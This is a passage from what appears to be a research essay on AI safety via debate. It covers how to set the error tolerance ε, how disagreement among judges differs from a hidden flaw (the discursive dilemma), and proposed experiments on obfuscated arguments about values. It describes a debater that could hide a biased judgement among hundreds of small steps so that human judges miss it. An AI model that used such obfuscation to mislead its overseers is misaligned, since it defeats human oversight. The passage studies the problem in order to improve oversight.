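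Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger, more expert teams with more time can sometimes produce better answers for comparison. Where that isn't possible, developers could raise ε until the AI stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets the limit by usefulness rather than safety. Comparison with a better team's answers is less reassuring for moral questions than for technical ones, because the team may share the bias it is supposed to reveal.

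### Disagreement without a hidden flaw

People can also disagree about values without anyone having made a mistake. Three judges might each reject the repugnant conclusion for a different reason:

| | Adding happy people while benefiting everyone else is an improvement | A higher and more equal level of welfare is better | "Better than" is transitive | Z is better than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
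| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent and can say which premise they reject, so nothing is hidden. But each premise has majority support, so if Bob disputes one and a majority vote settles it, Alice wins with a conclusion that all three judges reject. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. A debate before one judge at a time would avoid it, because Bob could attack the premise that judge rejects.

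This also suggests a way to tell the two problems apart. A well-informed Bob can predict which step each judge will reject when the judges hold different worldviews. If the argument has a hidden flaw, he can predict that they would eventually reject the conclusion, but not which step they would blame.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts that some disagreements between people and cultures will last even after unlimited reflection. It recommends that an AI recognise such cases and either choose an option that is reasonable under every view or leave the matter for people to discuss further. Waiting is usually safe, but some decisions are too urgent, such as those a driver must make when the brakes fail.

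Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question has no clear answer. In their holiday example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. To beat her, Bob would need to find an advantage of Bali that Alice could not cast doubt on by citing any advantage of Alaska.

### Has anyone tested this?

Nobody appears to have tested obfuscated arguments on value questions. Barnes and Christiano and the later experimenters kept to factual or technical questions.

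Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that someone could believe debate works for questions about photographs of cats and dogs and still doubt that it could talk people out of mistaken moral feelings. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias.

Experimenters don't need to know every right answer to study questions about values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving them White-sounding or African American-sounding names. The names alone changed how often employers replied. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name.

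A test of obfuscation could use the same idea. Alice would defend rejecting an applicant by presenting several hundred small judgements about the application. At least one of them would have gone the other way if the applicant had had a different name. Both debaters would know that the name had changed the outcome, but not which judgements it had affected. The experimenters could compare how often judges upheld these rejections with how often they upheld rejections in which the name had made no difference.
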